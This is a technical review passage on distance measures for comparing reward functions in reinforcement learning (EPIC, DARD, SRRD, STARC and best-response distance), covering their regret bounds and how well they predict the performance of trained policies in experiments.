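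A separate test added random noise to the shaped reward. With noise of up to five times the largest reward, all three methods did about as badly as no canonicalisation. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With 100 transitions to correct and 100 state–action pairs to average over, SRRD needs about a million reward values and EPIC about ten thousand. DARD's computation grows at the same rate as SRRD's.

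### Random, expert or mixed coverage

All three methods also depend on the coverage distribution. The usual choices are transitions from a randomly acting agent, an expert, or a mixture of the two.

Random transitions include many mistakes, so they test how the rewards score bad behaviour. But a random agent rarely reaches states that require skill. In Bouncing Balls, small samples from a random agent often contained no reward, which left the correlation undefined. The DARD paper therefore used expert transitions there to test the effect of sample size.

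Comparing two rewards on expert transitions tests them in the states a good policy visits most, but these transitions contain few mistakes. The rewards may match on everything the expert does and still differ on what happens after a mistake.

The choice of transitions can change a distance severalfold. In Reacher, the DARD distance for the network trained on possible moves rose from 0.050 with random transitions to 0.184 with expert ones. In Bouncing Balls, it fell from 0.028 to 0.013. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coverage distribution, although DARD ranked the rewards in the same order with both kinds of transitions.

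In another test, the researchers created 128 rewards by randomly weighting the three parts of the Reacher reward (distance from the target, size of the action and reaching the target), then trained a policy on each. Small DARD distances were generally associated with high returns under both kinds of coverage. But with random transitions, some rewards with a very small penalty for large actions were far from the true reward and still trained good policies. Those policies moved quickly to the target and then stayed almost still, so the penalty mattered only for the first few steps. Random agents take large actions all the time, which gives the penalty much more weight in the distance than it has for a trained policy.

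In the two-state example, the EPIC distance between R and the altered reward that gives 0.6 for staying at x is 0.30 with random coverage. An expert that starts at x goes to y and stays there, so its canonical reward under R is 0.5 on every step. Correlation is undefined when one reward is constant, so the distance is undefined with expert coverage. With a mixture that puts half the weight on random transitions and half on staying at y, the distance is 0.24. It is lower than with random coverage because staying at x has less weight, although the two rewards differ there by as much as before.

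A mixture can also hide disagreement, just as pooling a reward model's scores over many prompts can. If both rewards are high on expert transitions and low on random ones, this difference can produce a high correlation even if the rewards disagree within each group. Computing a separate distance for each group avoids this.

Ma and colleagues' correlation test for Eureka also used a kind of mixture, the transitions from a whole training run on the Eureka reward. These may contain little of the behaviour that the expert reward would have encouraged. Adding transitions from policies trained on both rewards would help fill such gaps, but these distances are supposed to make that training unnecessary.

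## Does a small distance guarantee a small loss?

Someone who trains an agent on a substitute for the true reward mostly wants to know how much true return the agent will lose. A distance between the two rewards helps with this only if it comes with a bound on that loss, called regret. Gleave and colleagues proved such a bound for EPIC, and Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances called STARC to have stronger bounds.

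### EPIC's regret bound

Let R_A be the true reward, R_B the substitute, and π_A and π_B policies that are optimal under each. The regret of following π_B instead of π_A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers what the two optimal policies do. It must be large enough that K times a transition's coverage probability is at least the probability that either policy makes this transition at any given time step. For example, if a transition has a coverage probability of 1/400 and one of the policies is certain to make it at some step, K must be at least 400.

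The proof first canonicalises both rewards and scales them to a root-mean-square size of 1. Switching from π_A to π_B can't lower the return under R_B, so any loss under R_A comes from differences between the two rewards along the two policies' paths. The average difference over the coverage distribution is at most 2D, and the average difference at each step is at most K times that. Summing over all steps and both policies gives 4KD/(1 − γ). Undoing the scaling multiplies this by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂ because EPIC's formula has four terms. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* follows the same steps for SRRD, whose formula has eight terms, so its bound has 32 in place of 16.

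To see how strong the bound is, take an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, which has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 possible transitions. With uniform coverage, K is 400 if the agent always starts in the same state, each action always has the same result in a given state, and the optimal policy is deterministic, because the first transition is then certain. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, so the root-mean-square reward is 1. Returns then lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ). The bound is 6,400·D/(1 − γ), which is smaller than this only if D is below about 0.0003, corresponding to a correlation above 0.9999998.

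A sparser reward raises the threshold slightly. If one of the 400 transitions has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, the root-mean-square reward is 0.05 and the threshold is about 0.003. If ‖R_A‖₂ is instead the square root of the plain sum of squares, it is 20 times as large in both cases, which makes the bound even weaker. For comparison, the smallest EPIC distance between a true reward and a learned one in the DARD tests was 0.014, in a much larger environment.

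The bound is loose even in the two-state example. The EPIC distance between R and the altered reward that gives 0.6 for staying at x is 0.30, K is 4, and the root-mean-square reward is 0.71, so the bound on the regret is about 136. No policy can lose more than 10, and the actual regret is zero because the two rewards have the same optimal policy.

K is smaller when the coverage distribution is closer to the distribution of transitions under the optimal policies. If no move can fail, only 40 of the 400 transitions are possible, and uniform coverage of those 40 lowers K to 40. But the bound then no longer applies if a change makes other transitions possible, and fitting the distribution more closely would require knowing the optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues also prove a version for continuous spaces. It assumes a limit on how fast rewards can change between neighbouring transitions and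 replaces K with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

In practice, then, the bound rarely gives a useful number, but it does show that regret goes to zero at least as fast as the distance.

### How STARC measures distance

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Unlike EPIC, it compares two rewards in one particular environment, so it can ignore S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. It has three steps:

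1. Replace each reward with a canonical version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The replacement must be linear, and it may change a reward only in those two ways.
2. Divide the canonical reward by its norm, which removes scale. A canonical reward of zero stays as it is.
3. Take the distance between the two results, using any norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

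Using the L2 norm in the last two steps and halving the result gives the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards when those rewards average zero. The main difference from EPIC is therefore how the rewards are canonicalised.

Skalse and colleagues' simplest canonical version is called Value-Adjusted Levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return, under the reward R, of following a fixed policy from s. The policy can be any one, provided it is the same for both rewards.

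Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution, and the result no longer depends on s′. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V by Φ in every state. So −V(s) rises by Φ(s) and γV(S′) falls by γΦ(S′), which cancels the shaping. The result is called the advantage of action a, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the policy from the start.

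In a large environment, one can train a neural network to predict V for an agent that acts at random, then estimate the average from sampled moves. This requires a simulator or a real environment to sample from, but it doesn't require searching for a good policy.

Another option is the canonical version with the smallest L2 norm. It resembles the version that Jenner and colleagues proposed, but also removes S′-redistribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it, with the L2 norm and half the L2 distance, as the standard member of the family.

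To see the effect of removing S′-redistribution, suppose an agent can either try a move that succeeds 80% of the time or wait. One reward pays 1 for success and nothing for failure, and the other pays 0.8 for trying, whatever the outcome. Both pay 0.5 for waiting. Trying earns 0.8 on average under either reward, so the two rewards order all policies identically. An agent that acts at random earns 0.65 per step on average, so Value-Adjusted Levelling gives 0.15 for trying and −0.15 for waiting under both rewards, and the STARC distance between them is 0.

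EPIC doesn't use the 80% success rate. With equal weight on the four combinations of action and outcome, the canonical rewards have a correlation of exactly 0, so the EPIC distance is 0.71. If the success rate falls to 10%, trying is worth only 0.1 under the reward for success but still 0.8 under the reward for trying. The best policies become opposites and the STARC distance rises to 1, while the EPIC distance stays at 0.71.

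### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under R₁ and R₂. The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The condition means that switching from π₁ to π₂ does not lower the return under R₂. The left side is the return the switch loses under R₁, and the bracket on the right is the range of returns policies can attain under R₁. If d is sound, a small distance ensures that every such switch loses only a small share of that range.

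The distance is complete if there is also a constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A small distance is then also necessary for low worst-case regret. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards that each give all policies the same return.

This regret also counts switches between policies that are not optimal. In the two-state example, an agent that starts at x and never leaves it returns 6 under the altered reward and 0 under R. A policy that goes to y but leaves it again about three times out of four returns 6 under both rewards. Switching from this policy to never leaving x does not change the return under the altered reward, but it loses 6 out of a range of 10 under R. No other switch that this regret counts loses more, so the worst-case regret is 0.6, even though an agent trained to optimality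 on the altered reward would lose nothing. Such switches matter when training stops before the agent reaches an optimal policy.

### Why STARC distances are sound and complete

The proofs are easiest to follow using the geometric picture behind the policy-ordering theorem. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its transition counts. These points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. In the two-state example with a start at x, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies of going to y and staying there, moving back and forth between x and y, and never leaving x. A reward corresponds to the direction within the polytope in which return increases fastest.

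A small angle θ between the directions of R₁ and R₂ is enough to ensure a low worst-case regret. A move that doesn't lower the return under R₂ can lower it only slightly under R₁, by at most the slope of R₁ times the polytope's diameter times sin θ. The range of returns under R₁ is at least the slope times the polytope's smallest width. Dividing the loss by this range gives a worst-case regret of at most sin θ times the ratio of the diameter to the smallest width.

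The lower bound requires the polytope to contain a small ball, which it does if every state is reachable. Crossing this ball at a right angle to the direction of R₂ leaves the return under R₂ unchanged. If θ is at most 90 degrees, the crossing can lower the return under R₁ by the slope of that return times the ball's diameter times sin θ. The range of returns under R₁ is at most the same slope times the polytope's diameter. Dividing the loss by the range shows that the worst-case regret is at least sin θ times the ball's diameter divided by the polytope's. Angles above 90 degrees allow even steeper losses.

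Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle, and is therefore both sound and complete. Their proof uses two facts. Canonicalisation is linear and merges only rewards that order policies the same way, so projecting canonical rewards onto the polytope can't reduce a positive angle to zero. In a finite-dimensional space, all norms are within constant factors of each other.

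Any other distance that is both sound and complete is bilipschitz equivalent to STARC, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. If d₁ is complete, L₁·d₁ is at most the worst-case regret as a share of the range. If d₂ is sound, this regret is at most U₂·d₂. Therefore d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)·d₂, and swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives a bound on d₂ in terms of d₁.

Two equivalent distances can still rank the same candidates in opposite orders. The table compares R with the altered reward and with another variant of R that gives 0.7 for moving from y to x. All three distances are STARC distances that use the L2 norm and half the L2 distance.

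| Compared with R | 0.6 for staying at x | 0.7 for leaving y |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret from x, share of range | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Value-Adjusted Levelling, random policy | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Value-Adjusted Levelling, policy that always chooses y | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Smallest canonical version | 0.37 | 0.23 |

If V came from the policy that always chooses y, a researcher choosing between the two variants would pick the one with the higher worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish which members of the family work best.

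Calculating a numerical bound also requires values for the constants. The general proof shows only that U and L exist, but one member of the family has a simple explicit U. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of attainable returns is a valid norm for canonical rewards. If we divide each canonical reward by its range and define the distance as the largest difference on any transition, their lemmas give U = 2/(1 − γ), or 20 in the two-state example. With the random policy for V, the resulting bounds on the worst-case regret are 0.73 and 0.39 for the two variants, fairly close to the true values of 0.60 and 0.33. But finding the range requires the best and worst policies under each reward, and in a large environment, finding those policies requires the training that a distance is meant to replace.

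### The dispute over EPIC

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete, and that the same is true of any similar distance that removes only shaping and scale. This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to any switch to a policy that is no worse under R₂. They object that the bound limits the loss only relative to the size of the reward function, ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the range of attainable returns is very small.

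The move that succeeds 80% of the time can show this too. Suppose two rewards both give 1 for success, −4 for failure, and 0 for waiting, so that trying averages zero. One then adds 0.1 for trying, and the other subtracts 0.1. The agent should always try under the first and never under the second, so following the wrong reward loses the entire range. The EPIC distance is only 0.024, because both functions share the same large rewards for success and failure. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number would bring the distance as close to zero as one likes. In an environment without chance, large shared rewards for impossible moves have the same effect.

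For a single known environment, this is a serious flaw. A loss of 0.1 per step is small compared with rewards of 1 and −4, but it is all the agent could have gained. It is better here to compare the loss with the range, which reflects only what the agent's choices can affect.

If the success rate in this example is unknown, EPIC's small distance is a fair description of the two rewards across environments. Trying is worthwhile above a success rate of 78% with the bonus and above 82% with the penalty, so the optimal policies are opposite only between those rates. The distance is misleading at 80%, which falls in that range.

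On completeness, Skalse and colleagues give two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first is 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small amount ε if it moves to another. The second swaps these values. Because both values are positive, both rewards rank policies the same way under any dynamics, by how often they take that action. But the rewards differ by more than shaping and scale, so the EPIC distance between them is not zero. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.70, almost the same as for unrelated rewards.

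Gleave and colleagues state that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argue that no distance can give one in every environment. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are. This holds only if the rewards don't depend on the action, but one pair of different rewards that meets this condition is enough for the argument.

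STARC avoids this problem because it depends on the dynamics. In the random environment, rewards of this kind canonicalise to zero, so the distance between them is zero. EPIC can't assign them zero distance, because they may differ in other environments. But the two rewards with swapped payments agree in every environment, so EPIC's large distance between them is an error even for a metric that doesn't use the dynamics.

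Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, because one can estimate a STARC distance from samples without knowing the transition probabilities. For a different environment, one can use samples from that environment. This works well when the environment of interest is available to sample, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve a reward before anyone knows where it will be used, which is the case Gleave and colleagues had in mind. Their guarantee for that case is too loose to determine whether a distance of 0.1 is acceptable.

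### Is STARC the complete answer?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have provided "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) repeat that STARC bounds performance differences from above and below and that any distance with the same property must be equivalent to it.

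*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* raises the question of whether the true return falls smoothly or sharply as the distance grows, and whether the fall is predictable. For worst-case regret in a fixed environment, the two theorems show that the loss grows in proportion to the distance, up to constant factors, so it cannot jump from negligible to large at some tiny distance.

Without values for U and L, we can't tell whether a STARC distance of 0.1 is good or bad. These constants also depend on the environment, because a long, thin polytope allows a wider gap between the upper and lower bounds. The typical distance between unrelated rewards isn't clear from the literature either. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which applies STARC to rewards inferred from behaviour under wrong assumptions, puts almost all reward functions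 at a distance close to 0.5. But if it uses the standard STARC distance, the figure should be closer to 0.71, the distance between two rewards at right angles, because most pairs in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, although researchers can estimate the distances in a continuous environment by sampling. The proofs rely on all norms agreeing up to constant factors. This fails in infinitely many dimensions, so extending the proofs would take a new argument. The theorems also assume a single agent in a Markov decision process, and Skalse and colleagues suggest extending the work to several interacting agents.

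The most debatable choice is to define regret by the worst case over all policies. In the table, both variants of R have the same optimal policy as R, but a complete distance must still assign them a positive distance from R. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. Completeness therefore depends on this definition, and someone who is sure that training will reach the optimum has reason to prefer a distance that STARC's uniqueness theorem excludes.

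Some later researchers require less than a pseudometric. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers learned rewards that someone will use later, possibly in an environment not yet observed. It requires only a premetric, which doesn't have to be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality.

### Best-response distance

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that compares only the best behaviour. In the paper, a predictor sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, and guesses the learner's reward function after each step. The learner doesn't act optimally at first, like someone who tries several film genres before finding out that they enjoy thrillers.

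In the simplest case there is only one state, so a reward is just a number for each action. Let R* be the learner's true reward and b_t the best action according to the predictor's guess at step t. The best-response distance over T steps is

D = Σ_t [max_a R*(a) − R*(b_t)]

This measure needs no regret bound because it is the regret of acting on the guessed rewards. It is not symmetric. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and guessed rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Acting on the guessed rewards loses 0.1 per step. Swapping the true and guessed rewards raises the loss to 1 per step.

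A low best-response distance is easy to achieve. The predictor can give a reward of 1 to the learner's most recent action and 0 to all others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's regret over T steps is at most f(T), this predictor's distance is at most 1 + f(T), or |S| + f(T) in an environment with |S| states. If the learner's average regret goes to zero, so does the predictor's.

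They also prove that, for such a learner, no predictor can guarantee that its average error in the reward values shrinks. Someone who always picks the same action may get nothing from the others, or may like all the actions equally. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so any sequence of guesses has a total error that grows in proportion to T for at least one of the two.

More informative behaviour makes a stronger result possible. Suppose the learner comes to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βR*(a)), where β is a known constant. It still sometimes takes inferior actions, and how often it takes them reveals how much worse they are. Here Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the largest error in any action's reward, and a simple predictor that uses the observed frequencies achieves them.

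STARC would penalise a predictor that only copies the learner's last action. If the true rewards for three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the guessed rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the best-response distance is zero, but the STARC distance is 0.46 (using a random policy for V and half the L2 distance). The difference matters if the best action becomes unavailable, as in Gleave and colleagues' example with states A, B and C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that identifying only the best action might not be very useful in practice, and that one may want a reward that also leads to the desired behaviour in a different environment.

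## Do the distances predict how trained policies perform?

The regret bounds are so loose that the case for relying on a distance has to come from experiments. The most direct test is to measure how far several rewards are from the true one, train policies on each, and check whether the closer rewards give better policies. A weaker test is to check only that a distance gives sensible values for rewards whose relationship is already known.

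### Rewards with a known relationship

Gleave and colleagues started with the weaker kind. In their PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward adds shaping to it. Each has versions with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. A fifth reward is minus the distance from the origin.

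EPIC recognised the sparse and dense rewards as equivalent, while NPEC and ERC put one such pair more than 0.5 apart.

At full precision, ERC was the fastest of the three, taking about 23 minutes for all 25 comparisons, while EPIC took just under two hours. The paper's main text gives 31 hours for NPEC, but its appendix gives about eight. Even eight hours is twice the estimated time for training policies on all five rewards, so NPEC saves no time over the rollout method here.

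The same comparison on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, was less one-sided. NPEC did badly again, but ERC gave reasonable results, since all the rewards had similar shaping. The Hopper rewards were for running or backflips, either forwards or backwards. EPIC gave every pair of a running reward and a backflip reward a distance of about 0.71, meaning no correlation, while ERC gave smaller distances to pairs that reward the same direction. Gleave and colleagues say that ERC may be attractive in some circumstances but warn against using it alone.

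### Learned rewards in a maze

For the stronger test, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from data that the true reward had generated:

- Regression fitted a network directly to the true reward's values.
- Preference learning fitted a network to comparisons between short trajectories.
- Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trained a policy to imitate an expert while a second network learned to tell the two apart. The reward comes from the second network. In one version it depends only on the state, and in the other it also depends on the action.

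Gleave and colleagues then trained nine policies from scratch on each reward and scored them with the true reward. They repeated this in a second maze with the wall in a different place, where a policy from the first maze runs into the wall. The rewards and distances come from the first maze. Returns closer to zero are better. Mirage is a reward they designed to make the distances misleading.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
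|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, EPIC clearly separates the rewards that work from those that don't in both mazes. The AIRL rewards show why this is useful. The imitation policies learned alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the first maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so anyone judging the rewards by those policies would have accepted both. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed, which is consistent with their EPIC distances. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the moves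 the imitator makes but not for the different moves of a policy learning from scratch.

The test provides little evidence about cases between success and failure, because no learned reward has a distance between 0.10 and 0.40. The distances also don't reliably rank the good rewards. The preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is under every coverage distribution, yet policies trained on it performed better in the second maze. They even outperformed policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

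Gleave and colleagues also saved each reward model at several points during its training and trained policies on the saved versions. They report that distance and regret were highly correlated. This is some evidence that the distances predict how policies perform, but both quantities tend to fall as a reward model improves, so we would expect some correlation anyway.

A cut-off that works in this maze would not work elsewhere. Policies trained on a reward at an EPIC distance of 0.40 failed here, but in the Bouncing Balls test from the DARD study, policies trained on a reward at an EPIC distance of 0.69 did as well as any. Most of that 0.69 came from impossible moves.

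### How much the result depends on coverage

The expert in these tests is an agent trained on the true reward. For the mixture, an agent switched between the random and expert policies with probability 0.05 at each step. The EPIC distance of each of the four learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two across these distributions, and their ranking stayed the same.

The other measures were less stable. The next table shows the state-only AIRL reward's distance from the true reward divided by the preference reward's distance from it.

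| Measure | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ERC | 22 | 1.5 | 12 |
| NPEC | 96 | 2.0 | 50 |

With expert coverage, NPEC also ranked the two AIRL rewards in the opposite order and gave several distances above 1.

Gleave and colleagues then tried four deliberately odd distributions. One shuffled the states and actions of a random agent, so that most transitions were physically impossible, and another drew states from a bell curve. EPIC ranked the learned rewards in the same order as before in both cases, but the distances of the good rewards rose, reaching around 0.4 with the bell curve.

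The other two distributions changed EPIC's ranking of the rewards. One confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal. The regression reward, which trained good policies, then had a distance of 0.705, the same as an unrelated reward. This is probably because the true reward hardly varies inside the square, so the network's small errors made up most of the variation. The last distribution came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal, and under it the two AIRL rewards swapped places. The paper says that the ranking changed under only one of the four distributions, but its table shows changes under both of these.

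### Mirage

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. This state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and not on the way to the goal. A random agent rarely gets there and an expert almost never does.

With random coverage, Mirage is only 0.017 from the true reward, a correlation of more than 0.999. That is closer than any of the learned rewards, yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The regret bound allows this because random coverage gives almost no weight to the transitions that the best policy under Mirage makes, so the bound's constant K must be large.

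Mixed coverage raised the distance to 0.397, while under the four odd distributions it never exceeded 0.05. The expert's steps took the agent around the wall, and the random steps then took it away from the goal and, often enough, to the mirage. Gleave and colleagues use this result to support their advice to cover plausible transitions broadly. But the mixture worked because the mirage happened to be within reach of an agent that wanders off the expert's path. In a larger environment, such a state could easily be somewhere neither policy goes.

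They also point out that any black-box test, including the rollout method, can only evaluate a reward on the transitions it visits. That is true, but the rollout method trains an agent to seek high reward, and on Mirage such an agent is more likely than a random one to visit the state where the reward is wrong. The poor returns in the table suggest that the trained agents did visit it.

### Thousands of random environments

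The PointMaze experiment compares five faulty rewards in two mazes. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and stochastic transitions, and several rewards for each environment. For every pair of rewards, they computed the regret and 223 measures, then correlated each measure with the regret.

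The measures combine different ways of canonicalising, rescaling and comparing rewards. With the L2 norm for rescaling and comparing, as in the original EPIC, the correlations with regret were

- 0.778 for EPIC
- 0.782 for DARD
- 0.856 for STARC, using Value-Adjusted Levelling with a random policy.

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in regret that each distance accounts for, which is about 61% each for EPIC and DARD and 73% for STARC. Replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873 and its share to 76%.

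STARC's lead didn't depend on one choice of norm. When both methods used the same norms, STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases. The test measured regret only for optimal policies, while completeness concerns switches between any two policies. STARC therefore did well even on a kind of regret for which its lower bound gives no guarantee.

Norms mattered more for EPIC, and one combination of them cut its correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052. That combination rescaled each reward by its largest probability-weighted value, then took the largest unweighted difference on any transition as the distance. A single impossible transition can therefore determine the distance, even though it has no weight in the rescaling.

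A variant of STARC that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution could do as well as the full version if its norms weighted transitions by their probability. Skalse and colleagues think this is because such norms ignore impossible transitions and give little weight to unlikely ones. Much of STARC's advantage may therefore come from using information about which transitions matter in the environment. EPIC is designed to work without this information, so it is at a disadvantage in tests where the environment is fixed and fully known. Such tests are still the relevant ones for someone who knows the environment.

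It is less clear what the result means for rewards that people or learning algorithms produce. Such rewards have structure, and their errors tend to be concentrated in particular places, as with Mirage. There is no reason to expect this of random rewards. A single correlation over all pairs also doesn't show how well a distance orders rewards that are already close to the true one, and those are the rewards a developer usually has to choose among.

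### Estimating STARC in a larger environment

In a 32-state environment, a computer can calculate STARC distances exactly. Skalse and colleagues also estimated them from samples in Reacher, the robot-arm task, where each state is 11 continuous numbers. They compared the original reward with four others: a randomly shaped version, a version with a second, less important target, a random reward, and the negative of the original.

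The distance is not halved, so it ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite rewards, with unrelated rewards at 1.41. The last column converts each estimate d into the correlation it implies, 1 − d²/2.

| Compared with the original | Correct distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly shaped version | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second target added | not known | 1.26 | 0.21 |
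| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the one for the equivalent reward is closer to the value for unrelated rewards than to the value for equivalent ones. Skalse and colleagues say this is probably because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. That would explain why the first distance is too large, but not why the last one is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because they pull the correlation towards zero and therefore every distance towards 1.41.

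Such errors arise easily in large environments, where a neural network has to learn V separately for each reward. If the network doesn't fit the shaping exactly, some of the shaping remains. EPIC's estimate avoids this problem because shaping cancels in it even with few samples.

Skalse and colleagues don't consider the inflated values a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. That is reasonable if the errors are about equally large for all candidates. But a reward whose V is hard to learn would look further away than it is, and could rank behind one that really is further away. The regret bound is also useless if a perfect reward can get an estimated distance of 0.9. Anyone who uses STARC in a large environment should at least compare a reward with a shaped copy of itself first, to find out how large the error is.

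A possible workaround, described in the paper's appendix, is to compute V in a separate environment where this is easy. This would still remove shaping. But if the second environment has different dynamics, it would not generally remove S′-redistribution, so the result would no longer strictly be a STARC distance.

### Using EPIC to choose a skill

A distance that predicts performance should also help in picking a policy. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, by researchers who did not help design EPIC, tries this. An agent first practises without a task and learns a range of skills, such as pushing a block in various directions. Each skill has a code, a short list of numbers. A second network learns to recognise which skill produced a given movement, and its output for one code serves as the reward for that skill. Every skill therefore comes with a reward function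 and a policy already trained on it.

Given a task, Intrinsic Reward Matching (IRM) searches for the skill whose reward is closest to the task's reward in EPIC distance, and uses that skill. The search needs the task's reward function and a rough idea of the possible states, but the robot doesn't have to try anything out. The table compares this method with trying ten random skills in the simulator and keeping the best, and with picking one skill at random. The scores are task rewards before any further training, averaged over three runs.

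| Task | Skill chosen by EPIC | Best of ten trials | Random skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 95.9 | 85.0 | 16.7 |
| Push a block | 80.2 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Move a kettle | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Open a sliding cabinet | 5.00 | 4.81 | 2.00 |
| Open a hinged cabinet | 175 | 175 | 7.0 |
| Flip a light switch | 182 | 190 | 53.7 |

Choosing skills by EPIC distance worked about as well as trying them out, and far better than choosing at random. On a simple task of moving to a point on a plane, the skills with the smallest distances reached the goal, while those with the largest moved directly away from it. When the task was to visit two goals in order, the skills with the largest distances visited them in reverse order.

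The paper also replaced EPIC with plain L1 and L2 distances between the rewards. The score of the chosen skill fell from 21.0 with EPIC to 8.7 with L1 and 7.9 with L2. Letting the search adjust the scale lowered the score further, so scaling alone doesn't explain EPIC's advantage.

Other results are less favourable. On the pushing task, IRM beat every trial-based method at only the shortest of the four code lengths compared. On the longer tasks, where the arm had to push a block around a barrier or into a tunnel, IRM's best variant clearly won on both hard versions but lost on both easy ones, and the best variant differed between tasks.

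The choice of sampled states mattered here too. IRM usually drew states from the whole workspace. When it drew them from a range that covered only a small part of most environments, the score fell from about 20 to between 3 and 6. The EPIC distances also worked poorly with very sparse task rewards. On a square with sides of 1, they were almost no use to the search when the task gave reward only within 0.03 of the goal, but they were usable at 0.07. The rewarded circle covers about 0.3% of the square in the first case and 1.5% in the second, so random samples rarely land in it. Many practical measures of success give reward only when a task is complete, so comparing a reward with one of them is likely to have the same problem.

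### Small tasks and synthetic rewards

In all these experiments the researchers had the true reward as a formula, so they could use it to calculate distances, generate error-free training data and score policies. Yu and colleagues recommend distances for evaluating rewards offline when a dataset contains the true rewards. They also call the link between a reward model and the final policy's performance ambiguous, and advise combining several kinds of evaluation.

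Data from people would be a harder test, because people make mistakes and are inconsistent, whereas the comparisons used to learn PointMaze's preference reward always agreed with the true reward. If the mistakes are random, more data will reduce their effect. If people systematically misjudge some kind of behaviour, the learned reward may be wrong in one region, and whether a distance shows this depends on how often samples from the coverage distribution fall in that region. Not all later studies tested whether distances predict how well a policy will perform. The 2025 experiments with SRRD tested whether a distance can identify which agent produced a set of trajectories.

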